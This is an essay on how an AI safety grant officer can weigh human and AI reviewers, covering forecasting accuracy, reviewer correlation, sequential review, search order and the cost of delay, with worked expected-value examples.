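*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight problems typical of AI research. The model or the expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. To reach the same score as the best human attempt, Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation would allow.

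Past results help predict whether a plan will work. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), giving language models knowledge drawn from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between their predictions and actual outcomes by 0.27. Across 13 models, this could improve the ranking more than switching models or having a model reason for longer. A fund that records how its past grants turned out could give its reviewers the same advantage.

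### Forecasting social and policy interventions

Laws and public campaigns work by changing what people do, so forecasts of social science results are a closer match for them. Researchers use the Social Science Prediction Platform to collect forecasts of their studies' results in advance. DellaVigna and Vivalt, in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 100 projects from the platform, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the real effect quite well. Academics were more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in the particular field made no difference.

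The average of many forecasts can be good even when individual forecasters are not. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large randomised experiments, on subjects such as psychotherapy and vaccination. Only 65% of individual experts could tell which of two policies had worked better.

That is a little better than the 61% the officer needs, but she is judging one plan, and judging one plan is harder than comparing two. Suppose a reviewer's impression of a plan is its true quality plus some random error. With a good plan and a harmful one side by side, the reviewer only has to notice which looks better. With one plan, the reviewer must also know how good a plan has to look before it is likely to help. If the errors follow a normal distribution, someone who is right about 65% of such pairs will be right about 61% of single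 plans, almost exactly at the officer's threshold. She could still gain about 3.5 points by ignoring mild doubts and stopping only for strong objections. (Otis's pairs were not all one good policy and one harmful one, so the conversion is approximate.)

Experts do less well on large social trends. In the tournaments described in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts*, teams of social scientists made monthly predictions of societal change. On average they did no better than simple statistical rules or a sample of the public. Scientists with expertise in the subject they were predicting were more accurate, which seems to conflict with DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding. Perhaps knowing a subject's history helps more with extending a trend than with guessing what a new treatment will do. An officer predicting how the public will respond to an AI safety campaign has to judge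 both the trend in public opinion and the campaign's effect on it.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong, but funders may rely on agreement because they rarely find out how accurate their reviewers are. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, individual experts sided with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, although the majority was right only about half the time. The 75.1% figure also overstates how much the experts agreed, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would side with their majority 69% of the time.

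*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways of reducing risks from AI models. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and between 70% and 91% said so of reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. At least 91% thought each measure technically feasible. Nobody compared these opinions with what happened when someone adopted the measures, so the survey doesn't show whether the experts were right. The survey was also based on the assumptions that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them. A real audit bill could fail on any of those points, and 87% agreement that audits would be effective doesn't mean the bill has an 87% chance of working.

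Reviewers often do not agree much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, on a scale where 1 would mean that scores differ only because applications do. Reaching 0.75, which researchers usually call good, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, the opposite of what the team expected. Specialists may notice different things, in which case some of the disagreement is useful.

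Reviewers of AI research have been agreeing less as submissions have increased. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the correlation between two first-round reviews of the same paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 for the 2027 conference. In the paper's simulation, a second set of reviewers would accept 47% of the papers the first set accepted, compared with 32% if they chose at random.

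Discussion makes reviewers agree more, mostly because those with low scores raise them. When Arbuzov and colleagues applied the typical score changes of 2025 to simulated reviews, the correlation between reviewers' scores rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that deserved their places, meaning they would rank high enough over many independent reviews, fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation leaves out anything reviewers learned from authors' replies, so real discussions may do more good. But when the NeurIPS conference gave 882 papers to two separate committees in 2021, discussion barely raised the correlation between the committees' scores, from 0.575 to 0.586.

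In *APRES* (2026), committees of language models agreed with each other more often than the two human NeurIPS committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of papers. This agreement doesn't show that the models were accurate, because a model that makes the same mistake every time is also consistent.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, in which a reviewer score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. A reanalysis found that almost all of this association came from the top 2% of applications. Among the top 20%, which includes the usual funding cutoff, the scores were barely better than chance at identifying the stronger projects. Citations are a crude measure of success, but the pattern is discouraging because review is most useful when a decision is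 close, and that is where these scores were least predictive.

### Finding errors

Reviewers also look for mistakes already in a plan, such as a wrong calculation or a test that can't show what the applicant says it will. Researchers can measure this skill by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) describes a test of 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Each reviewer received three papers with nine major errors in each. They found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper and, according to the abstract quoted by the economist Chris Blattman, 3.0 in the last. Training had little effect on later performance. The reviewers did much better with one familiar flaw, biased randomisation, which more than 60% caught.

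These counts probably understate how well reviewers can reject a bad paper. A reviewer from an earlier test at the same journal explained why in a letter to Times Higher Education. He had listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. The test paper had eight errors, so he would have scored three out of eight for a correct verdict, even though a funder deciding whether to stop a project needs only one fatal flaw.

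A reviewer who misses most errors can still be valuable if false alarms are rare. With the deception tool's stakes, a reviewer who catches a third of the harmful plans and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones is worth 45 × 1/3 − 70 × 0.05 = 11.5 points. A reviewer with the same catch rate is worth nothing if they wrongly flag more than 21% of the good plans.

An error report is also easier to check than a forecast. The officer can only decide how much to trust a reviewer who says the tool will probably make developers complacent, but if the reviewer says the test data includes examples the tool saw in training, she can ask the applicant. If the report is wrong, checking it wastes an hour of someone's time, but she doesn't have to reject a good project because of it.

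Reviewers do better when they are told what to look for. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used an online tool that took them through a checklist. They correctly judged an average of 6.39 of nine items, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review process. A fund could build a similar list from the problems that Si and colleagues' first reviewers missed, starting with the comparisons a project will make and the computing it will need.

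Language models are now good at finding planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran eleven AI systems on them. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent papers, and the best systems found 71% of those in astrophysics and 81% of those in machine learning. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies. The human reviewers at the medical journal found about 30%, but they read different papers with different errors, so the rates are not directly comparable.

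In both studies, the models also had more trouble finding errors when the evidence was not on the page. Together, the systems found 93 of Litvak's errors, and the seven they missed were all places where he had deleted something a careful reader would expect. In the astrophysics papers, most systems did badly on misquoted sources. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which downloads and reads the cited papers, did best but still caught fewer than half. The deception tool's main danger is similarly hard to assess from the page, since it depends on how developers will behave after they read about the tool.

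### Legal mistakes and political backlash

None of these experiments tested lawyers or political staff on a draft bill, but there is reason to expect these specialists to do better at reviewing one than the researchers did at predicting what would succeed. A lawyer checking whether a bill conflicts with an existing statute compares two texts. This is more like finding a mathematical error than predicting an experiment's result, because the answer usually exists already and another lawyer can check it.

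Some reviewers know things the officer doesn't. A legislative aide may know that a committee chair has promised to block any bill with a licensing requirement. A researcher at an AI company may know that the company tried the same detection method last year and abandoned it. One such fact can settle a decision, and the reviewer doesn't have to be good at forecasting to supply it.

Political backlash is harder to classify. Someone who has worked in a legislature will recognise wording that has caused trouble before, much as reviewers at the medical journal recognised biased randomisation. But whether a campaign will turn the public against AI safety in two years is a forecast about society, and the tournaments give little reason to trust anyone's answer. So the officer should choose reviewers according to the failure she is worried about, and ask what they know that would stop the plan before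 asking whether they think it will succeed.

### What cheap AI review changes

AI review costs almost nothing compared with a human expert's time. Litvak paid about 30 cents a paper for the best system. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI generated all the AI reviews for its 2026 process within 24 hours, for less than a dollar a paper. Participants who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey shows only that these participants liked the reviews, but there is better evidence that the reviews are good.

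In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, which probably helped the AI. It made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, often because it lacked information about a subfield's conventions or exaggerated a minor issue. No human had raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points. Different AI reviewers also repeated each other far more than humans did, so running several adds less than their number suggests.

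Models vary widely in the share of errors they find. With the same prompt, three leading models in Zubeldia and colleagues' study differed by about 50 percentage points, and two small models trained specifically on peer reviews found almost no errors. Developers have already replaced most of the models in these studies with better ones.

An AI check makes a later human review less valuable to the officer. Suppose a third of harmful tools are harmful because of a technical error in the proposal, and an AI reviewer catches 70% of those. It then stops 7 of the 30 harmful tools in every hundred. If she checks each reported error herself, so that false alarms never stop a good tool, this is worth 0.07 × 150 = 10.5 points. A human reviewer who is right 80% of the time about the remaining plans then adds 0.23 × 0.8 × 150 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 13.6 points, down from 22 without the AI check. A human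 review that uses 15 points' worth of resources is therefore no longer worth getting once the AI check is in place.

The human would be more useful answering a different question, such as how developers are likely to use the tool. The officer would also have to read the AI's output. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and he did not measure how many were right.

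Applicants can run the same AI check before they apply. This should improve their proposals, but they will already have fixed most of the errors that AI finds easily, so the officer will learn little from a clean AI review about whether to fund the tool.

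## How many reviewers to ask and when to stop

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time raises the officer's expected value from 25 points to 47. Perfect information would raise it to 70, so more reviewers can add at most 23 points in total. How much they add depends on how she combines their verdicts and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Adding a second and a third reviewer

Suppose that each reviewer is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake about a tool makes another's no more likely. In odds, a 30% chance of harm is 3 to 7. Reviewers are four times as likely to flag a harmful tool as a good one, so each flag multiplies the odds of harm by four. Each clearance divides them by four, so a flag and a clearance cancel out.

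Funding is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm, or odds of 2 to 3. If equal numbers of reviewers flag and clear the tool, the odds of harm are still 3 to 7, a 30% chance, and the officer should fund it. One extra flag raises the odds to 12 to 7, a 63% chance, and she should turn the tool down.

With two reviewers, the possibilities are:

| Verdicts | Tool would help | Tool would do harm | Contribution from funding |
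|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear it | 44.8% | 1.2% | 43 |
| They disagree | 22.4% | 9.6% | 8 |
| Both flag it | 2.8% | 19.2% | −26 |

She funds the tool unless both flag it, and her expected value is 43 + 8 = 51. With three reviewers she funds it if at least two clear it, which happens to 89.6% of good tools and 10.4% of harmful ones:

0.7 × 0.896 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.104 × 150 = 62.7 − 4.7 = 58.

The first reviewer adds 22 points, the second 4 and the third 7. If the first reviewer clears a tool, a second opinion can't change the officer's decision, because a flag would only return her to a 30% chance of harm, at which she funds anyway. The second reviewer therefore helps only by clearing tools that the first one flagged. The third breaks ties. Two reviewers disagree 32% of the time, which returns the officer to her starting estimate, where another review is worth 22 points. The third reviewer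 therefore adds 0.32 × 22 = 7 points on average. A fourth adds about 2 points and a fifth about 3, bringing the total to 63.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are right more often than not, and vote independently.

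An officer who sees a split panel shouldn't conclude that the review has failed, because even a panel that meets these conditions will often be split. Five reviewers who are each right 80% of the time all agree only a third of the time, and they split three to two about a quarter of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases.

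She should still consider the margin of the vote. In another of Sasahara and colleagues' examples, fourteen advisers are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. A vote of two to nothing is equally reliable, because the other twelve votes in the eight-to-six split cancel out. For the deception tool, a clearance by three votes to two is no stronger evidence than a clearance from one reviewer.

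### Majorities and vetoes

A fund with five independent reviewers can require anywhere from one clearance to five before it pays out. For tools like this one, the results are:

| Clearances required | Good tools stopped | Harmful tools funded | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03% | 67% | 40 |
| Two | 0.7% | 26% | 58 |
| Three (majority) | 6% | 6% | 63 |
| Four | 26% | 0.7% | 51 |
| Five (unanimity) | 67% | 0.03% | 23 |

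Requiring all five reviewers to approve is worse than having no review at all, with an expected value of 23 rather than 25. It stops nearly every harmful tool but also two thirds of the good ones, because five fallible people often fail to agree even on a good tool. If every reviewer has a veto, each one after the first lowers the fund's expected value, from 47 with one reviewer to 43, 35, 29 and 23. Dalton and Vollmer's complaint about groups in which everyone must agree holds here even though every member is competent and well-meaning.

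Requiring unanimous approval makes sense when the possible harm is enormous. After four clearances and one flag, the odds that the tool is good are about 149 to 1. The officer should let the lone objector stop it only if a harmful tool would lose more than 149 times what a good one would gain. That would be a loss of about 15,000 points instead of 150. A few AI safety interventions might have stakes that high, but a six-month research stipend almost certainly doesn't.

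An officer who is keen on a project may easily fall into the opposite rule and keep asking people until one of them approves. If she is willing to ask up to five, she will find someone to clear a harmful tool 67% of the time. Her expected value is 40, compared with 47 if she asks one person and follows their advice.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Real reviewers are rarely independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose n reviewers each estimate a plan's value, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ. The error in their average has variance

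σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m independent reviewers it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five reviewers with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Experts' opinions can be much more correlated than that. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures exaggerate the problem because they are correlations between forecasts, not errors, and two excellent forecasters will agree closely because both are nearly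 right.

Grant reviewers' errors seem to overlap less. In Hesselberg and colleagues' Norwegian data, two reviews of the same application correlated at roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Even if shared errors caused all of that correlation, five reviewers would be worth about 2.5 independent ones. The overlap could easily be greater in AI safety, a small field where many people read the same forums and have worked at the same few organisations. Review procedures can also add to it. At the ARM Fund, an error in the investigator's assessment may affect every score, because the other managers read the assessment before scoring.

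Broomell and Budescu also modelled where the correlation comes from. Judges agree more when the pieces of evidence they use are correlated with each other, when they give those pieces similar weights, and when their judgements contain less random noise. The correlation within the evidence matters most. A fund can therefore get more from two reviewers by giving them different evidence. For instance, one could read the proposal while the other interviews people at AI companies who might use the tool.

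The formula was derived for averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes. Suppose that half the time all five reviewers rely on the same published evaluation and give the same verdict, and half the time they judge independently. The correlation is again 0.5. A majority vote is worth 47 points in the first case and 63 in the second, so it is worth 55 on average. That is more than two independent reviewers would give her but less than three would.

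Shared mistakes weaken unanimous verdicts the most. If five independent reviewers all clear the tool, the chance of harm is about 1 in 2,400. If the reviewers instead all share a source half the time, it is 1 in 14. In that case, four clearances and one flag should reassure the officer more than five clearances. The chance of harm falls to 1 in 150, because the flag shows that the reviewers weren't all repeating the same source. Real overlap is usually partial, but Sasahara and colleagues point to related work on a "paradox of unanimity", in which overwhelming agreement becomes less reassuring once a systematic failure is possible.

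AI reviewers can make many of the same mistakes, so a panel of them may provide far fewer independent judgments than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On the main set of questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The first five provided 90% of that. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. By the same kind of calculation, ten human judges would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

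The best single model roughly matched the full panel on one set of questions and beat it on two others, but identifying that model required knowing the answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges but still beat every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, which suggests adding a model from another developer rather than using a new prompt with the same model. But Kohli found a much smaller gap between same-family and cross-family correlations, and the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel came from different developers.

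### When an outsider is worth more than a colleague

A less accurate reviewer can improve a panel more than a better one. Broomell and Budescu give a formula, due to the psychologist Robin Hogarth, for how closely a group's average opinion tracks the truth:

group correlation with the truth = √n × v / √(1 + (n − 1)r),

where v is the average correlation between a member's opinion and the truth, and r is the average correlation between members' opinions.

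If three colleagues' opinions each correlate at 0.5 with the truth and at 0.6 with each other, their average correlates at 0.58 with the truth. Adding a fourth colleague of the same kind raises that only to 0.60. Adding instead an outsider whose opinion correlates at only 0.4 with the truth, but at only 0.1 with the colleagues' opinions, raises it to 0.66. An equally independent outsider whose opinion had no correlation with the truth would lower it from 0.58 to 0.52.

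The officer also has to consider which verdicts could still change her decision. After one clearance, the odds of harm are 3 to 28, and a flag must multiply them by more than 6.2 to make her stop. A flag from another reviewer who is right 80% of the time multiplies them by only 4, so asking one more such reviewer at this stage is worth nothing on its own. Suppose she can instead ask a former employee of an AI company who would recognise a third of the harmful tools as repeats of something that failed there, and would wrongly flag only 2% of the good ones. Their flag multiplies the odds by about 17, and asking them is worth 0.06 × 1/3 × 150 − 0.56 × 0.02 × 100, or about 2 points.

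A habitual critic is useful in the opposite situation, when the first reviewer has flagged the tool. Suppose the critic flags 95% of harmful tools but also half of the good ones. Clearance from this critic divides the odds of harm by ten, but an objection is weak evidence because the critic objects to most things. Asking the critic and funding the tool if it is cleared is worth 0.07 × 100 − 0.012 × 150 = 5.2 points, compared with 4 for asking a second ordinary reviewer. Funders who bring in a sceptic to test a plan that everyone likes may therefore be using the sceptic in the wrong situation, unless the sceptic gives reasons they can check.

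### One reviewer at a time

So far the fund has decided in advance how many people to ask. It can usually do better by asking one person, updating the odds, and then deciding whether to ask another. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the theory of such sequential tests during the Second World War. In Wald's test, an investigator keeps collecting evidence until the odds cross an upper or a lower limit, then stops and acts.

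Suppose each review costs the officer 10 points. Her best policy is to fund the tool as soon as clearances outnumber flags by one and to turn it down once flags outnumber clearances by two. One path goes like this:

1. She starts with odds of harm of 3 to 7. A single review is worth 22 points and costs 10, so she asks for one.
2. The reviewer flags the tool, and the odds rise to 12 to 7. If she had to stop here, she would turn it down and get 0. But there is a 42% chance that another reviewer will clear it, which would make funding worth 25 points again. That chance is worth 10.5 points, slightly more than the review costs, so she continues.
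3. The second reviewer clears the tool. The odds are back to 3 to 7, and she asks a third.
4. The third reviewer clears it too, and the odds fall to 3 to 28. One more flag could not change her decision, so she funds the tool.

She has spent 30 points and knows no more than if the first reviewer had cleared it. On average, though, the policy needs far fewer reviews than this:

| Policy | Average number of reviews | Value before costs | Value after costs |
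|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| One reviewer | 1 | 47 | 37 |
| Two at once | 2 | 51 | 31 |
| Three at once | 3 | 58 | 28 |
| One at a time | 1.6 | 56 | 39.5 |

Asking reviewers one at a time gives nearly the benefit of asking three for little more than half the cost. But it takes longer when they disagree, which matters if the tool is urgent.

Asking whether the next answer could change her decision is a good way for the officer to decide when to stop, but it can make her stop slightly too soon. When reviews cost very little, she has to think more than one answer ahead. In this example, it would take two flags in a row to change her mind after one clearance, and she should keep going if each review costs less than about 5.6 points.

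She should set both limits before she starts. If she decides as she goes, it is tempting to stop after the first welcome verdict but continue after every unwelcome one, and so end up with the one-clearance rule. She should also change the odds by less than a factor of four when a new reviewer has relied on the same sources as an earlier one.

### Whom to ask first

Reviewers also differ in price and in what they are likely to know. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem. Someone called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a known cost of opening. She opens them one at a time, stops when she likes and keeps only the best prize. Each box has a reservation price z, which is the guaranteed prize that would make her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. Ignoring delay, z solves

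cost of opening = E[max(prize − z, 0)].

The searcher should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once she has a prize that exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

Sometimes the best option to try first has a lower average payoff than another. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop and would save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. Developing only alpha is worth 55.5, and developing only omega is worth 19.7. Yet starting with omega is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha, because a success with omega ends the search. How little omega would save if it failed doesn't affect the order, since the company can always fall back on alpha.

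For an officer, the equivalent of omega is someone, such as a legislative aide, who will probably have nothing to add but might settle the matter with a single fact.

If every success is worth the same, the rule becomes very simple: try the option with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Weitzman notes that this is also the best way to look for a lost object. A fatal flaw in a plan is a bit like a lost object, with different reviewers looking in different places. Suppose the deception tool's 30% chance of harm comes from three possible flaws, and each reviewer would notice only one of them:

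| Reviewer | Chance of finding a fatal flaw | Cost in points | Chance per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former AI company employee | 6% | 1 | 6% |
| Specialist in deception research | 12% | 4 | 3% |
| Expert on how developers use safety tools | 12% | 6 | 2% |

Asking the reviewers in this order and stopping at the first fatal flaw uses 9.7 points on average, compared with 10.3 for the reverse order. The saving is small because most of the time there is no flaw to find, so the officer asks all three reviewers whatever the order. Order matters more when the officer is likely to stop early.

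The rule suits a search for one decisive objection better than it suits a vote. Weitzman assumes that the boxes are independent and that only the best prize counts. Olszewski and Weber point out in *A More General Pandora Rule?* that the original rule doesn't cover cases where the payoff depends on everything Pandora has found, as it does when the officer weighs three mild doubts together. The officer can also fund a tool that nobody has reviewed, whereas Pandora must open a box before taking it. *Pandora's box* shows that without this restriction, ranking the boxes by a single number isn't optimal in general.

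### When the first adviser is an AI

An AI review costs so little that the chance-per-point rule will nearly always put it first. But the first review can affect whether an officer asks anyone else. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a perfectly rational decision maker who gets free AI advice and then chooses how much information to gather from costlier sources. The advice can make her final decisions worse on average when there are three possible states of the world, but never when there are only two, as with the deception tool.

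In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat each patient. Treatment gains 3 points for a severe case (10% of patients), gains 1 for a low-risk case (30%) and loses 3 for a patient who should not have it (60%). Without AI, the doctor runs tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 points per patient before the cost of testing. An AI then identifies every severe case perfectly. The doctor treats those patients and no longer tests or treats the others. Her decisions are now worth 0.300 points per patient, which is 17.6% less.

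The doctor hasn't made a mistake, because she saves 0.244 points on testing and ends up better off overall, but her patients end up worse off. The same split can occur in grantmaking, because a fund pays for its own reviews while other people are affected by the results. The two-state guarantee would no longer hold if the deception tool had a third possible outcome, such as being useless but harmless.

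People who aren't perfectly rational may stop asking questions for worse reasons. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments. They asked 3,132 participants hard questions about visual details in films and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In the second experiment to offer AI advice both with and without money at stake, participants with no money at stake got 11% of answers right with AI and 28% without. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones made participants consult the AI less, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

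Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether participants would have looked for better information, and a film quiz with deliberately bad advice differs greatly from a grant decision with a good model. Their confidence result is still worrying, because an overconfident grant officer is unlikely to seek a second opinion. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average without stakes rose from 30 to 76 when AI was available, although accuracy fell.

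She may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat AI advice as independent of what they already know. Whether the advice helps depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The advice always helps if the overlap is below one half. Above that, advice from a weak AI makes the person's judgement worse, and the greater the overlap, the better informed the AI must be for its advice to help. If the overlap is three quarters and the person's own evidence is as strong as their prior knowledge, the advice helps only when the AI knows more than the person does, and then the person would do better to adopt the AI's answer outright.

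Double counting can reverse a decision about the deception tool. Suppose two AI reviewers flag it and a human reviewer clears it. An officer who treats these as three independent opinions puts the chance of harm at 63% and turns the tool down. If the second AI merely repeats the first, she has only one flag and one clearance. The chance of harm is then still 30%, and she has given up 25 points by turning the tool down.

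In the experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), human judgements and AI recommendations were related but not highly correlated, so a human and an AI may make a better pair of reviewers than two AIs. A fund can protect that advantage by asking the human for a written verdict before showing them the AI's findings.

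## Delay and closing windows of opportunity

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time raises the deception tool's expected value from 25 points to 47, provided the officer can still fund the tool once the review is done. By then, the researcher may have taken another job, or developers may have settled on another way to test their models. An intervention's window of opportunity is the period in which it can still have its effect.

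Let p be the probability that the window is still open when the review ends. If the window has closed, the officer gets 0 whatever the verdict, so waiting for the review is worth 47p. Funding the tool immediately is worth 25. She should therefore wait only if p is above 25/47, or about 53%.

To turn this into a time limit she needs the closing rate, which is the chance per month that an open window shuts. If that rate is a constant λ, the window is still open after t months with probability e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Waiting and acting are equally good when 47 × e^(−λt) = 25, which gives a break-even delay of

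t = ln(47/25) / λ = 0.63 / λ.

At a closing rate of 10% a month, that is 6.3 months. (The formula spreads the risk evenly over each month. If exactly one open window in ten shut each month, the answer would be 6.0.)

AI safety funders take anywhere from a week to eight months to decide. This table gives the gain from a review of each length over funding the tool at once:

| Length of review | Closing rate 2% a month | 10% a month | 30% a month |
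|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 21.8 | 20.9 | 18.9 |
| Two months | 20.2 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Six months | 16.7 | 0.8 | −17.2 |
| Eight months | 15.1 | −3.9 | −20.7 |

Speed can make up for a good deal of inaccuracy. At 10% a month, a reviewer who is right 70% of the time and answers within a week gives the officer an expected value of 34.7 points, almost the same as the 34.8 points from one who is right 80% of the time but takes three months. Even an infallible reviewer isn't worth waiting more than 10.3 months for, because by then the 70 points from perfect information have shrunk to 25.

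How long she should wait also depends on how good the plan looked at the start, and urgency is a reason to skip review mainly when the plan already looks good. If the chance of harm is 20%, funding the tool at once is worth 50 points and the better review raises that only to 58, so she should wait no more than a month and a half. If the chance of harm is 40%, funding at once is worth 0, no better than dropping the plan. She then loses nothing if the window closes during the review, so any free review that might finish in time is worth having.

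### Late benefits and stale findings

Delay also causes a gradual loss while the window is still open. Suppose the tool does its good or its harm evenly over the next two years, after which developers will have moved on to models it can't read. A two-month review removes two of those 24 months, so the officer's expected value falls from 47 to 43 even if the window is certain to stay open. If this were the only loss from delay, she could wait about 11 months. A closing rate of 10% a month would by itself limit her to 6.3 months, and the two together limit her to about 4.3.

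The verdict can also go out of date as models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.5 in two months, 3.2 in six months and 10 in a year.

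That growth rate is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. If the 3.6-month doubling time were wrong by 10% in either direction, six months of growth would still be between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. The time horizons are less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

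Nobody has measured how quickly this makes a safety review obsolete, but an invented rule can illustrate it. Suppose a reviewer's advantage over a coin toss starts at 30 percentage points and halves whenever the time horizon doubles. After one doubling, which takes 3.6 months, a verdict that was 80% reliable is 65% reliable, and the review is worth less than 5 points. After 5.3 months the verdict's reliability falls below 61%, the level at which a flag could change the officer's decision, so the review is no longer useful to her.

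Some findings last much longer than this. A lawyer's opinion that a bill conflicts with an existing statute will outlast several generations of models. A test showing that the tool catches deception is evidence about the models tested, so the officer should ask which ones they were and whether anyone still uses them.

Forecasts can become outdated even faster. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest METR had measured was about five hours. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts "already feel much too conservative". The 12-hour estimate was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured public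 models at up to 27 hours, but they used a new and harder set of tasks, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Cotra was closer in January or in March.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice between acting early and learning more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

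The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The newer wording adds that a bad measure may be hard to remove. The first edition also suggested a partial solution, in which companies and governments decide beforehand what evidence will trigger which safeguards. This avoids the months of argument that would otherwise follow the evidence, though it doesn't produce the evidence any sooner.

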